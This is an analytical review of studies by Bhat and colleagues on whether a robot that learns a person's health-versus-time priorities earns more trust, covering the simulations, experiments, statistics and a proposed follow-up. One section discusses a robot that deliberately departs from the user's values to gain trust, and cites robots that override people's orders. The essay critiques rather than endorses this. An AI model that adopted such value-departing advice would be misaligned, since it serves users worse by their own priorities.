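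The adaptive robot first gives cautious people the same bad advice, and keeps their trust only because it learns from their rejections before the failures accumulate. This result is more informative than the split itself because the rules of the simulation do not guarantee it.

The comparison favours adaptation, however, because 0.5 is a poor fixed weight for cautious people. At the drone's usual readings, a robot fixed at 0.7 would give suitable advice to everyone whose own weight is between about 0.53 and 0.91, without learning anything. It would lose the trust of people whose weight is below 0.5, but Bhat and colleagues expect most people to care more about the soldier's health than about time. A well-chosen fixed weight might therefore do nearly as well as adaptation for most participants.

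### Why a perfectly matched pair can lose trust

Matching reward weights did not keep trust high when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. Bhat and colleagues explain that the robot seems overcautious because it maximises expected reward, while the person judges it by the reward they observe.

Take a person and a robot who both have a health weight of 0.95, at a site with a reading of 0.1. The expected reward is

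$$-10 \times 0.05 = -0.5$$

with protection, and

$$-10 \times 0.95 \times 0.1 = -0.95$$

without it. The robot recommends protection, which is the right choice by the person's own weights. If the reading is accurate, the site is empty nine times out of ten. The person has then lost 0.5 points for nothing, the advice counts as a failure, and trust falls from 0.60 to 0.50. One time in ten a gunman is inside, and the advice has saved the person 9 points. Trust then rises to 0.64.

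Over ten such sites, a person who always follows this advice loses 5 points, while one who always goes in unprotected would lose 9.5 on average. But the good advice fails nine times and succeeds once, so trust in it drops to 0.24. Advice to go in unprotected would have succeeded nine times and failed once, raising trust to 0.71.

The difference between expected and observed rewards only partly explains the loss of trust. The simulated person also counts successes and failures without considering their size, so nine small losses outweigh one large gain, even before the model gives failures extra weight. A person who added up their gains and losses would come to appreciate the cautious robot, because the average observed reward approaches the expected one over many sites.

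Risk has the opposite effect on this pair. The robot recommends protection at nearly every site and fails at sites without a threat, so it loses the most trust in safe towns. Under the earlier table's assumptions, final trust is 0.23 at a threat level of 0.3 and 0.55 at 0.7. A perfectly matched pair in a safe town ends up with the same trust as a mismatched pair in a dangerous one.

Something similar happens just above 0.5. Bhat and colleagues note that trust can be lower at the boundaries between the regions even when values match. If both weights are 0.51 and the reading is 0.9, the expected reward is −4.59 for going in unprotected and −4.9 for using protection, so the robot recommends going in unprotected. The soldier is injured nine times out of ten. Each time, the person loses 5.1 points instead of the 4.9 they would have lost with protection, and the recommendation counts as a failure.

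These examples treat each reading as the true probability of a threat. But in the simulation, the computer first decides whether a site holds a gunman and then generates the reading. If readings for empty and occupied sites rarely overlap, almost no site with a reading of 0.1 is dangerous. A robot that treats that reading as a 10% chance of a threat would then be overcautious, and the person would be right to trust it less.

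The exception is also hard to reconcile with the chapter's claim that adaptation maintains trust "across the full spectrum of human values", because an adaptive robot that correctly learned a weight of 0.95 would give the same unpopular advice. A possible explanation is that the robot learns such a weight slowly. Its estimate is the mean of a belief that starts out uniform, so the estimate is too low for an extremely cautious person during at least part of the mission, and this error makes the robot's advice look better.

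### Do real people judge by outcomes?

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested this with 82 people in a virtual military mission. A robot led each participant towards a supply drop, but left the agreed route to cross a riverbed that it had detected as dry. Some participants then read that the shortcut had brought them there two minutes early, and others that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. Although the robot had made the same decision in both cases, participants rated its trustworthiness 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale after the good outcome.

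Some participants had heard the robot explain the detour, which raised their ratings but did not significantly change the effect of the outcome. This suggests that explaining cautious advice may not stop people from resenting it when the site turns out to be empty. The comparison with the simulation is imperfect because the robot in the failed mission had misjudged the riverbed, which gave people a good reason to trust it less, while the cautious robot in the worked example made no mistake.

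### What the model assumes and what the simulation found

The success rule directly implies that mismatched values lower trust, so no run could have shown otherwise. The effect of the threat level follows almost as directly from the equal penalties and the accurate drone. The simulation does show how much trust is lost when the trust parameters are fitted to real people, and that a robot can learn quickly enough to prevent most of that loss.

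The 2022 experiment by Bhat and colleagues supports part of the success rule, the idea that trust follows rewards. Participants' trust tended to rise after sites where following the advice earned more reward and fall after sites where it earned less. But the researchers did not estimate each participant's own weights, so the experiment does not support the more specific assumption that people score the advice by their personal priorities.

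Real people, unlike the simulated ones, may also care why the advice went wrong. In the virtual missions described in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), an explosive went off near each of 44 students while a partner was guiding them. The partner then said either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student completed two missions and heard one explanation in each.

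After the explosion, ratings of the partner's benevolence were about 3.1 on a five-point scale in both cases. They recovered to 3.8 when the partner blamed its sensor but fell to 2.7 when it said it had put speed first. Ratings of its ability recovered somewhat after either explanation. Half the students had a robot partner and half had a human soldier, and the pattern was the same for both.

The trust model would treat both explosions as identical failures, so it may underestimate how much trust falls when people realise that a robot has put saving time ahead of their safety. Participants in the search task would have to infer this from the robot's advice, whereas the partner in Kox and colleagues' study told people directly.

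### Would partial alignment be better?

Bhat and colleagues argue that full alignment with a very cautious person may reduce both performance and trust. They suggest, based on the extremely cautious pair, that a robot should sometimes compromise between its own values and the person's. They propose this for future research and did not simulate such a robot.

In the model, a compromise would certainly raise trust, because the robot's advice would nearly always look right to the person. For example, a robot with a health weight of 0.8 would advise a person whose weight is 0.95 to go in unprotected at a reading of 0.1 and to wait at a reading of 0.9.

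However, the compromising robot's advice at the low reading would be worse by the person's own weights, and higher trust would make them more likely to follow it. Suppose their trust is 0.25 in a fully aligned robot and 0.80 in the compromising one. At a reading of 0.1, their expected loss under the disuse model is about 0.63 points with the aligned robot and 0.90 with the compromising one. The extra trust doesn't help at a reading of 0.9 either, because this person would almost always send for protection without any advice.

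Partial alignment therefore makes sense only if something besides the person's own reward matters. Otherwise, the robot would be giving worse advice to gain more trust. The team saves time when the soldier skips needless protection, and a commander with a deadline might prefer that. Trust may also be useful for a later task in which the person needs the robot's help.

Research on robots that don't always obey offers limited support for a compromise. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study of human-robot teams in which the robot could override people's preferences. Teams performed better when the robot adapted to how cooperative the person was than when it always obeyed. Bhat and colleagues' 2024 conference paper summarises simulations by Milli and colleagues, in which a robot served an imperfectly rational person better by acting on its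 estimate of their preferences than by following every order. That robot disobeyed orders to serve the person's values, whereas a compromising robot would depart from those values.

Bhat and colleagues' later experiment with people could not show how much alignment matters in safe conditions, because it used a single threat level, 0.575, and had no low-risk missions.

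## What happened when people worked with a robot that adapted to them?

The simulated people lost trust in mismatched advice because the researchers had programmed them to. To see how real people react, Bhat and colleagues ran the two experiments in their 2024 conference paper with 54 students at the University of Michigan. The 30 students in Experiment 1 worked with robots that started from an informed prior, and the 24 in Experiment 2 with robots that started from a uniform prior.

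### Three missions with three robots

Each student played three missions of 40 sites, one with each robot. The non-learner assumed the student's weights equalled its own. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights but kept using its own, while the adaptive learner replaced its own weights with its estimate of the student's. Bhat and colleagues did not tell the students which robot they were working with.

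Every student in the 2023 pilot study worked with all three robots because Bhat and colleagues had found, in their 2022 experiment, that people differ widely in how their trust changes. If each robot had been given its own group of students, a robot could have scored badly just because its group contained more sceptics. A habitual sceptic who rated all three would mark all of them down, so the differences between the robots would still be informative.

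Playing three missions in a row brings practice and fatigue, so the researchers varied the order of the robots with a 3 × 3 Latin square. Such a square uses three orders, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, so each robot comes first, second and third equally often. It does not balance which robot comes just before which. In these orders, B follows A whenever B isn't first, so B might look good partly because A was poor. Using all six possible orders would have balanced this too.

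The choice of prior affected all three robots, even the non-learner, which never updates a belief about the student. The researchers seem to have used the prior to set the fixed weights of the robots that didn't adapt, as they had in the pilot. They explain the results of Experiment 1 by saying that the robot's reward function was already close to the student's, which can be true of a fixed robot only if its weights were chosen well. Experiment 1 therefore compared adaptation with a fixed weight based on data about similar people, while the fixed weight in Experiment 2 wasn't based on any data.

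### What the researchers measured

Before the first mission, the students answered questions about their age, studies, video-game experience, familiarity with AI, personality, general tendency to trust machines and way of making decisions. The published comparisons between the robots don't use these answers.

Bhat and colleagues measured trust in three ways, two of them based on slider ratings that students gave after every site. During each rating, the mission clock stopped and the screen again showed the threat level, the recommendation, the student's own choice, whether there had been a gunman and how long the search had taken. The researchers rescaled the ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and analysed both the average over the 40 sites and the last rating. The average covers the whole mission, while the last rating shows how much students trusted the robot at the end. Because it is a single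 answer, the last rating depends more on what happened at the final site.

The third measure, the nine-question trust questionnaire after each mission, comes from research by Muir and Moray on people who operated a simulated industrial process. Students use it to judge the robot as a whole, whereas when they give a rating at a single site, they may be thinking mainly of that site.

The researchers measured behaviour by counting agreements. They took the six statements about reliance intentions from a ten-item scale by Lyons and Guznov, keeping those that suited the task.

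The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task was. It normally covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, but they left out physical demand because the students were sitting and playing a computer game. Perceived performance is the answer to the performance question. That answer is also one of the five parts of the workload score, so changes in perceived performance and workload are not fully separate findings.

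Written as a formula, measured performance is

$$\text{Performance} = \hat w \times (\%\text{ of health left}) + (1-\hat w) \times (100 - \%\text{ of time spent})$$

Here $\hat w$ is the health weight that the student set on the slider before the mission.

Converting health and time to percentages fixes how an injury compares with a delay. Waiting 15 seconds for the armoured robot uses 1% of a 25-minute mission. An injury takes 5 points of health, which is 5% if the soldier starts with 100. Before the weights come in, then, one injury lowers the score as much as five delays, while the simulations treated the two as equal. With these values, protection raises the expected score when

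$$\hat w > \frac{1}{1+5d}$$

where $d$ is the threat level. For a student with a health weight of 0.5, that means any threat level above 0.2. With the simulation's equal penalties, the same student would never want protection. A robot that planned with equal penalties could therefore learn a student's weight perfectly and still give advice that lowered this score.

The score also depends on the health weight, which students set with a slider before every mission. A student who finishes with 90% of health and 20% of the time left scores 7 points lower with a weight of 0.7 than with 0.8, for the same play.

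### The results

The table gives the averages for both experiments. An asterisk marks a measure on which the three robots in that experiment differed significantly.

| Measure | Exp. 1: non-learner | Exp. 1: non-adaptive learner | Exp. 1: adaptive learner | Exp. 2: non-learner | Exp. 2: non-adaptive learner | Exp. 2: adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65* |
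| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64* |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6* |
| Agreements (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6* |
| Reliance intentions (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70* | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58* |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1* |
| Measured performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

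The researchers tested each row with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which checks whether averages from the same people differ by more than chance would explain. If the averages did, they compared the robots in pairs. They used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each pair, because three comparisons give three chances of a false alarm.

### Experiment 1: a good starting point left nothing to gain

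With an informed prior, the students trusted all three robots about equally. Average trust was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72 (p = 0.74), and the students agreed with each robot at about 36 of the 40 sites.

The null result is unlikely to be due to the small sample of 30 people. Based on the spread of the ratings, a rough 95% interval for the difference in average trust between the adaptive learner and the non-learner runs from about −0.09 to 0.07, even if we pessimistically assume that a student's ratings in different missions are uncorrelated. Adaptation may have had a small effect in either direction, but the experiment would have detected a gain of about 0.2.

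The only significant difference was that students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 compared with 4.34, p = 0.012 for the pair). Bhat and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that even slight adaptation may have made the robot harder to predict.

The result could also be due to chance. The Bonferroni correction covers the three pairs within each measure, but not the fact that the table has seven measures. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 30% even if the robots are equally good. The measures are related, so the true figure is probably lower. However, the adaptive learner also had the lowest questionnaire trust, the lowest measured performance and the highest workload. None of those differences was significant, but they aren't signs of a hidden benefit either.

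### Experiment 2: trust rose when the robot started from scratch

With a uniform prior, students trusted the adaptive learner most. Their average trust in it was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the non-learner and 0.45 for the non-adaptive learner. The gap between the adaptive learner and the non-learner is slightly more than one standard deviation of the students' ratings, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The adaptive learner scored higher than each of the other robots on all three measures of trust (average rating, last rating and questionnaire), with p-values of 0.003 or less.

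Trust also moved in different directions during the missions. Students trusted the two robots that kept their own weights less after the last site than on average (0.33 against 0.42 for the non-learner and 0.35 against 0.45 for the non-adaptive learner), so they seem to have kept losing trust as the mission progressed. For the adaptive learner, final and average trust were almost equal. In Experiment 1, the last rating was higher than the average for every robot, so trust was still growing at the end.

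The non-adaptive learner learns the student's weights but doesn't adopt them. Bhat and colleagues had expected this knowledge to change its recommendations somewhat, but the students hardly noticed any change. The averages for the non-adaptive learner and the non-learner are close on every measure of trust and reliance, and the students agreed with the two robots almost equally often. In this task, learning the student's weights had no measurable benefit unless the robot also adopted them.

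Students followed the adaptive learner's recommendations at an average of 35.6 of the 40 sites per mission, or 89%, compared with 70% for the non-learner. Agreement also varied less between students with the adaptive learner (a standard deviation of 2.9 sites) than with the non-learner (5.5 sites).

Reliance intentions rose from 2.16 with the non-learner to 3.58 with the adaptive learner. The higher score is still below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the students were less reluctant to rely on the adaptive learner but still not keen to. It is also close to the adaptive learner's 3.70 in Experiment 1, which was the lowest of the three scores there.

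### Workload and performance

Average workload in Experiment 2 was 31.1 with the adaptive learner, compared with 38.2 and 39.8 with the other two. The test statistic printed for this comparison must be a misprint, because it is too large for averages so close together. A missing decimal point would explain it, and the corrected value would still be significant.

The difference came from the questions about performance, frustration and effort. Students felt that they had performed better with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner (p = 0.044) or the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.037), and they were less frustrated (p = 0.017 and 0.032, respectively). Effort also differed across the three robots (p = 0.02), but the researchers report no significant difference between any two of them. They found no significant differences in mental demand or time pressure, so there is little sign that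 the adaptive learner reduced the amount of thinking. These results are weaker than those for trust, since several of the p-values are only just below 0.05.

Measured performance rose from 45.9 with the non-learner to 49.1 with the non-adaptive learner and 51.6 with the adaptive learner, but the differences were not significant. Bhat and colleagues conclude that adaptation kept performance the same, though their data are less definite. If a student's scores in two missions correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval for the adaptive learner's advantage over the non-learner runs from about −2 to 13 points, which includes both no effect and a gain that a team would care about.

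The University of Michigan's press release went further, calling the study the first to demonstrate that "trust and team performance improve" when a robot adapts. The students did rate their performance higher when the robot adapted. The game scores are only weak evidence of improvement, and in Experiment 1 the average scores were worse when the robot adapted.

### Comparing the two experiments

The adaptive learner earned much more trust than the non-learner in Experiment 2, mainly because trust in the non-learner was lower than in Experiment 1. The non-learner's average trust fell from 0.73 to 0.42, while the adaptive learner's fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The fixed robots did much worse in Experiment 2, and adaptation prevented most of that loss.

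This comparison needs some caution, because different students took part and the researchers did not test it. They also probably ran the experiments at different times. The pilot already used the uniform prior, and in its closing remarks the researchers proposed an informed prior for a future study. Experiment 1 therefore seems to have been planned after they had begun collecting data with the uniform prior, despite its number. Still, a drop of 0.31 in trust is hard to attribute to a different group of students from the same university, especially when trust in the adaptive learner fell by only 0.07.

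Adaptation is therefore more useful to a designer who has no data on similar users and would take a large risk by guessing a fixed weight. With such data, the designer could set a sensible fixed weight and, on this evidence, people would trust the robot as much as one that learns.

### Three publications, one set of participants

The group published its human results three times, so a reader could easily count them as three confirmations. The *Sitemap* page on Bhat's personal website dates all three publications to 2024, because the proceedings containing the 2023 pilot came out that year.

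The book chapter *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* presents its human experiment as a test of the simulations, but it is Experiment 2 again. Bhat and colleagues report 24 students with the same average age and number of women as in the conference paper. The averages for trust, agreement, workload and performance match that paper to the second decimal place, and the same workload statistic is misprinted in both.

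In the pilot, Bhat and colleagues tested 12 engineering students with the same three robots, the same number of sites and a uniform prior. The adaptive learner scored highest on every measure of trust, but with so few participants, not every comparison was statistically significant.

| Adaptive learner compared with | Average trust | Trust after the last site | Trust questionnaire | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
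| Non-learner | p = 0.044 | p = 0.044 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.003 |
| Non-adaptive learner | Not significant | p = 0.057 | p = 0.014 | p = 0.009 |

The pilot's conclusion also mentions an improvement in performance, although the paper gives no results for team performance.

These 12 students were very probably among the 24 in Experiment 2, although none of the papers states this explicitly. The pilot paper mentions that the group was still collecting data and that more data could make the borderline result significant. Bhat's web page about the talk calls the pilot's findings "initial results" from a project whose "full results" appeared at the 2024 conference. The ages are also consistent with an overlap. The pilot students averaged 21.9 years and the Experiment 2 students 21.4, so the other 12 would have averaged about 20.9, which is unremarkable for students.

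The three publications cover 54 different people if the pilot students are part of Experiment 2, and at most 66 if they are not, although the reported sample sizes add up to 90. The main positive finding, that adaptation raises trust when the robot starts without data about people, is based on 24 students, or at most 36, all at one university and playing the same game. The p-values in Experiment 2 are stronger, as one would expect from adding 12 people to the same sample, so they don't independently confirm the pilot.

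### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No replication of either experiment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In the Michigan group's follow-up, *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) compared a robot whose weights change with the situation to one whose weights stay constant. They used online participants to learn how the weights should change, but compared the two robots only in simulation, with risk levels chosen to bring out a difference between them. They describe the results as a starting point for a future study with people.

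Other papers on different questions have also cited the work. For example, *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) is about whether people go along with robots that show an awareness of values, which has more to do with social influence than with learning one person's priorities.

A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) comes closer. It paired people with robot policies that assumed either a risk-seeking or a risk-averse partner, so the assumption was right for some people and wrong for others. People rated a robot as less trustworthy when it had misjudged their attitude to risk, and their trust in it declined over time. Trust also fell in the two fixed robots in Experiment 2. But the researchers assigned the right or wrong assumption in advance, so the study supports the claim that a mismatch does harm without testing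 whether a robot can repair it by learning during the task.

In the largest related study, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues worked with 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, who make such trade-offs professionally. The researchers first assessed how each person makes hard triage decisions, such as how much they prioritize their own safety and whether they would leave current patients to search for more. Each person then saw decisions by AI systems that were closely aligned with them, badly aligned with them, or not aligned to anyone in particular, and rated their trust in each system.

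Closer alignment predicted higher trust, with a correlation of 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. Both correlations are reliably above zero but account for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The medical staff showed a clearer preference when they had to delegate decisions to either the aligned system or the baseline, choosing the aligned one 85% of the time. Unlike the Michigan students, the staff judged finished decisions instead of working with a system that was learning from them, so the study cannot show whether trust would have grown as the system adapted.

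## Why did trust rise when measured performance did not?

In Experiment 2, students' average trust was 0.23 higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their performance was 5.7 points higher out of 100, but that difference was not significant. In their 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues suggest that students usually had enough information to decide for themselves. The screen showed the threat level and the expected search time with and without the armoured robot, so students made much the same choices whichever robot advised them. Only the adaptive learner came to recommend those choices. On this account, more frequent agreement with the robot raised trust and lowered workload without changing the mission's outcome.

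### How much could good advice add?

Advice improves a mission only when it changes a choice for the better. Suppose a simulated student with a health weight of 0.8 and a rationality coefficient of 1 visits 23 occupied sites with a reading of 0.9 and 17 empty sites with a reading of 0.1. Under the simulation's penalties, and taking each reading as the true chance of a threat, the student's expected loss is about 65 points when deciding alone. If a robot always recommends the action that suits the student and the student's trust is 0.65, the expected loss falls to about 61.5. Nearly all of this gain comes from the empty sites, where the robot prevents some needless waits, because the student almost always chooses well at the occupied sites without advice.

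Trust matters more to team performance when distrust leads people to do something that hurts the team. In the table-clearing experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who distrusted the robot arm took the glass away from it, and the team earned less. By contrast, a student who distrusts a robot's recommendations can still read the scan and make a good choice.

Bad advice has a much larger effect in the same model. If the robot always recommends going in unprotected and the student's trust is 0.42, the average for the non-learner, the expected loss rises to about 113 points. In the game's own score, this student would finish about 37 points lower than with a well-matched robot, mostly because of about ten extra injuries. The observed gap was only 5.7 points, and the top of its 95% interval is about 13. So either the students followed unsuitable advice much less often than the trust-behaviour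 model assumes, or the fixed robots' advice was better than in this example.

Bhat and colleagues' explanation requires that students were deciding for themselves all along. The robot's learning algorithm gives little weight to students' acceptances of its recommendations because some of them may be deference. If the explanation is right, those acceptances were better evidence of the students' values than the algorithm assumed.

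Low trust ratings don't prove that students ignored the advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants rated one unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

The scores from the two experiments also hint that bad advice hurt some students' performance. With the non-learner, students averaged 61.5 in Experiment 1, where its weights apparently came from earlier data, and 45.9 in Experiment 2. Some of this drop may have nothing to do with the advice, because different students took part and scores with the adaptive learner also fell, from 55.8 to 51.6. But the adaptive learner's average was 5.6 points below the non-learner's in the first experiment and 5.7 points above it in the second. If a student's scores with two robots correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval for this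 11.4-point swing runs from about 1 to 21. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it is only weak evidence.

The students did not do especially well either. If the soldier starts with 100 points of health, a student with a weight of 0.7 and a score of 50 must have suffered at least six injuries, however much time was left. Average scores in Experiment 2 were between 46 and 52. Students may have deliberately risked some of those injuries to save time, but advice could probably still have raised their scores.

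Comparing how often students sent for the armoured robot in each mission would directly test Bhat and colleagues' explanation. If it is right, the counts should be nearly the same for all three robots. Their papers report the number of agreements but not these counts.

### Why agreement can raise trust by itself

People often can't check an adviser independently, so they may go by how often the adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) studied this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. People judged which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots, heard a virtual adviser's opinion, and then gave a final answer. In the first experiment, only half of the 46 participants were told when their final answer was wrong, but even those who weren't told valued the more accurate advisers. Agreement was a useful guide for them, because two people who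 judge independently and are usually right will usually agree.

Agreement stops being a useful sign of accuracy when the adviser shares the person's errors. The task was made hard enough that people would be right about 71% of the time. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with them on about 63% of trials, while an adviser who repeated their answers would agree every time but be right only 71% of the time. When Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement and accuracy separately in a later experiment, the trust ratings of people without feedback followed agreement.

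Students in the search task learned after each site whether a gunman had been inside, but they could not learn from this how many seconds a point of health was worth. They could judge that only by their own view, so a robot that kept matching it would look competent. The advice did suit them, so their trust was not misplaced, but the robot was only recommending what they already meant to do. Matching advice could also explain why they were less frustrated, since they had fewer recommendations to overrule.

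Higher trust may also have led students to agree more often. In the trust-behaviour model, an average trust of 0.42 and agreement at 70% of sites imply that a student deciding alone would have picked the non-learner's recommendation about half the time. With the same advice but a trust of 0.65, the model gives about 33 agreements per mission. The non-learner got 28 and the adaptive learner got 35.6. Under that model, higher trust could explain more than half of the extra agreements, but it would explain none of them if students always decided alone.

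People sometimes prefer an adviser who disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the decision that the person's measured values favoured but justified it with a competing value. Another appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite decision, and the third matched both. When people chose which one to ask for advice, they picked the chatbot with matching reasons and the opposite decision 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the one that matched only the decision and about eight points more often than the one that matched both.

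When people considered using the chatbots for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched both. The recommending robot in the search task gives no reasons, so its agreement with a student is almost the only sign the student gets of its priorities. Agreement is therefore a more plausible explanation for trust in this robot than for trust in advisers that explain themselves.

### Did the fixed robots have poor weights?

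The adaptive learner's lead in trust may come partly from being compared with weak alternatives, because the two experiments differed mainly in how much students trusted the fixed robots. In the pilot, Bhat and colleagues set the fixed robots' weights from the uniform prior. They don't specify whether they used its mean, 0.5, or drew weights at random, but the fixed robot in their simulations had a weight of 0.5.

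A robot with a weight of 0.5 that considers only the immediate reward never recommends protection under the simulation's equal penalties, so cautious students would have found it reckless at every occupied site. That could explain why trust in it was low and falling even if personalisation had no special benefit, because any robot with a sensible weight would have done better.

Whether this happened depends on the penalties in the robots' reward functions. The papers give these penalties for the simulations, but for the experiments with people they give only the losses in the game, not how the robot weighed them against each other. The table shows what a robot at 0.5 would recommend under three possible sets of penalties if it considered only the immediate reward.

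| Penalties for an injury and a delay | When the robot recommends protection | Health weights that its advice suits, at readings of 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10, as in the simulations | Never | Below 0.53 |
| 5 and 15, the losses in points and seconds | Never | Below 0.77 |
| 5 and 1, the losses as percentages of the total | At readings above 0.2 | 0.18 to 0.67 |

In the last row, the default is reasonable, because the robot would recommend protection at nearly every occupied site and advise against it at most empty ones. That the default is poor is therefore an inference from the simulations and the pilot paper, and the true penalties could show that it is wrong.

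The agreement counts also limit the inference. If the non-learner never recommended protection, then every rejection was a student sending for the armoured robot, and students rejected its advice only about 12 times per mission. A cautious student deciding alone would have sent for protection for most of the 23 occupied sites. The count is therefore hard to explain if the robot never recommended protection and students were cautious and decided for themselves. The fixed robots may sometimes have recommended protection, students may have followed advice they would not have chosen themselves, or students may have been less cautious than the researchers expected.

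The comparison served its purpose despite the poor default. Bhat and colleagues wanted to represent a designer with no data about users, and the adaptive learner started from the same uniform prior as the fixed robots. But even without data, almost any designer would guess that people mind injuries more than delays, and could have set a fixed weight well above 0.5.

### Could 24 students have revealed a gain?

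The experiment was far better at detecting a difference in trust than one in performance. The adaptive learner's lead over the non-learner was more than one standard deviation in trust, but only about a third of one in performance, where the standard deviation was near 17.5 points. If a student's scores with two robots correlate at 0.5, the differences between those scores also have a standard deviation of about 17.5. For a true difference of 5.7 points, the expected test statistic is then

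$$\frac{5.7}{17.5/\sqrt{24}} \approx 1.6$$

With 24 students, the test statistic has to reach about 2.07 to be significant at the 5% level. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 5.7 points only about a third of the time. A Bonferroni correction for comparing three pairs of robots lowers that chance to about one in five. The same calculation for trust gives a chance above 99%.

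The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because the published test statistic for performance in Experiment 1 implies a correlation of about 0.6. With that value, the chance in Experiment 2 would still be only about 40%.

With 24 students, Bhat and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.7 points, they would have needed about 75 students, or 100 with the correction. Park and colleagues, who expected an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, similarly estimated that they needed 75 to 100 people for their own study. Bhat and colleagues could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement in performance, although low power is not evidence that there was one.

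### What the performance score can miss

Some of the improvements that a well-matched robot could bring would barely change the score. For a student with a weight of 0.7, each injury lowers the score by 3.5 points, but each 15-second wait lowers it by only 0.3. A robot that saved this student ten needless waits would end the mission two and a half minutes sooner but raise the score by only 3 points.

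The slider setting used in the score may also differ from the weight that the adaptive learner infers from the student's choices. A student might set the slider to 0.8 because protecting a soldier sounds right, then play as if the weight were 0.6 once the clock is running. The adaptive learner would follow the choices and give riskier advice than the slider implies. The student would get the advice they wanted and trust the robot more, but their score would fall. The published results do not compare the learned weights with the slider settings.

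Students set the slider again before each mission, and a small change in its position can also shift the score by more than the difference between the adaptive learner and the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues could remove this noise from their existing data by scoring all three missions with each student's average weight.

### Was the adaptive learner harder to predict?

Students in Experiment 1 were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner. To explain this, Bhat and colleagues cite research on teamwork, which found that being able to predict a teammate's actions is vital.

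The study did not measure predictability, and students would have had few changes in the robot's advice to notice. With the simulation's penalties, moving the robot's weight from 0.7 to 0.8 would change its advice only when the drone gave a reading between 0.25 and 0.43, which it seldom does.

Experiment 2 offers a rough check, because the adaptive learner probably had much further to move from a uniform prior. If its adjustments put students off, they should have been clearly less willing to rely on it than in Experiment 1. The averages were almost the same, at 3.58 and 3.70. But the students in Experiment 2 were comparing it with much worse robots, which may have made them rate it more generously.

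Another possibility is that learning made the advice slightly worse. When a robot starts with an accurate weight, a student's slips mostly move its estimate away from the right value. This would fit the adaptive learner's lower average performance in Experiment 1, but that difference was not significant, and students agreed with both robots at 36 of the 40 sites.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

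Researchers could test most of these explanations together by having each student work with four robots. One would be the adaptive learner, starting from a uniform prior. A second would keep a fixed weight equal to the average of earlier participants. A third would change its weight during the mission exactly as an adaptive learner had done for some other student. The fourth would be an echo, which recommends whatever the student has just chosen. (It would have to disagree now and then, or students would see through it.)

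At each site, the student would choose, see the recommendation and choose again, so that the researchers could count the choices that the advice changed. In the second half of each mission, the screen would hide the drone's scan from the student but not from the robot. The scan has to stay visible in the first half because the adaptive learner learns from those choices, and without the scan a student's choice depends as much on their guess about the danger as on their priorities.

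| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Students had enough information to decide alone | The adaptive learner improves the score only when the scan is hidden |
| Agreement raises trust by itself | While the scan is visible, students trust the echo about as much as the adaptive learner |
| The fixed robots had poor weights | Students trust the robot with the average weight about as much as the adaptive learner |
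| Changing weights make a robot hard to predict | Students are worse at guessing the adaptive learner's next recommendation than the fixed robot's, and less willing to rely on it |

The drone should also give more readings between 0.2 and 0.8, where people with different priorities make different choices. In their 2025 simulation, Bhat and colleagues set the risk levels to bring out a difference between two robots, and found differences in both trust and team performance.

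In the 2022 experiment, Bhat and colleagues paid participants $20 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their time and the soldier's final health. This bonus requires an exchange rate between seconds and health, and participants may adopt that rate in place of their own. Researchers could instead calculate the bonus from the weight each participant gives to health relative to time, as long as participants set that weight before they learn how the bonus works. Otherwise they could choose the weight that made it easiest to score well.

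With about 100 students, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.7-point difference, provided they chose three comparisons in advance. Each student would play four missions of up to 25 minutes each, so play alone could take 100 minutes. With ratings and questionnaires added, the researchers would probably have to spread the missions over two sessions.

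## Does personalisation raise trust in other tasks?

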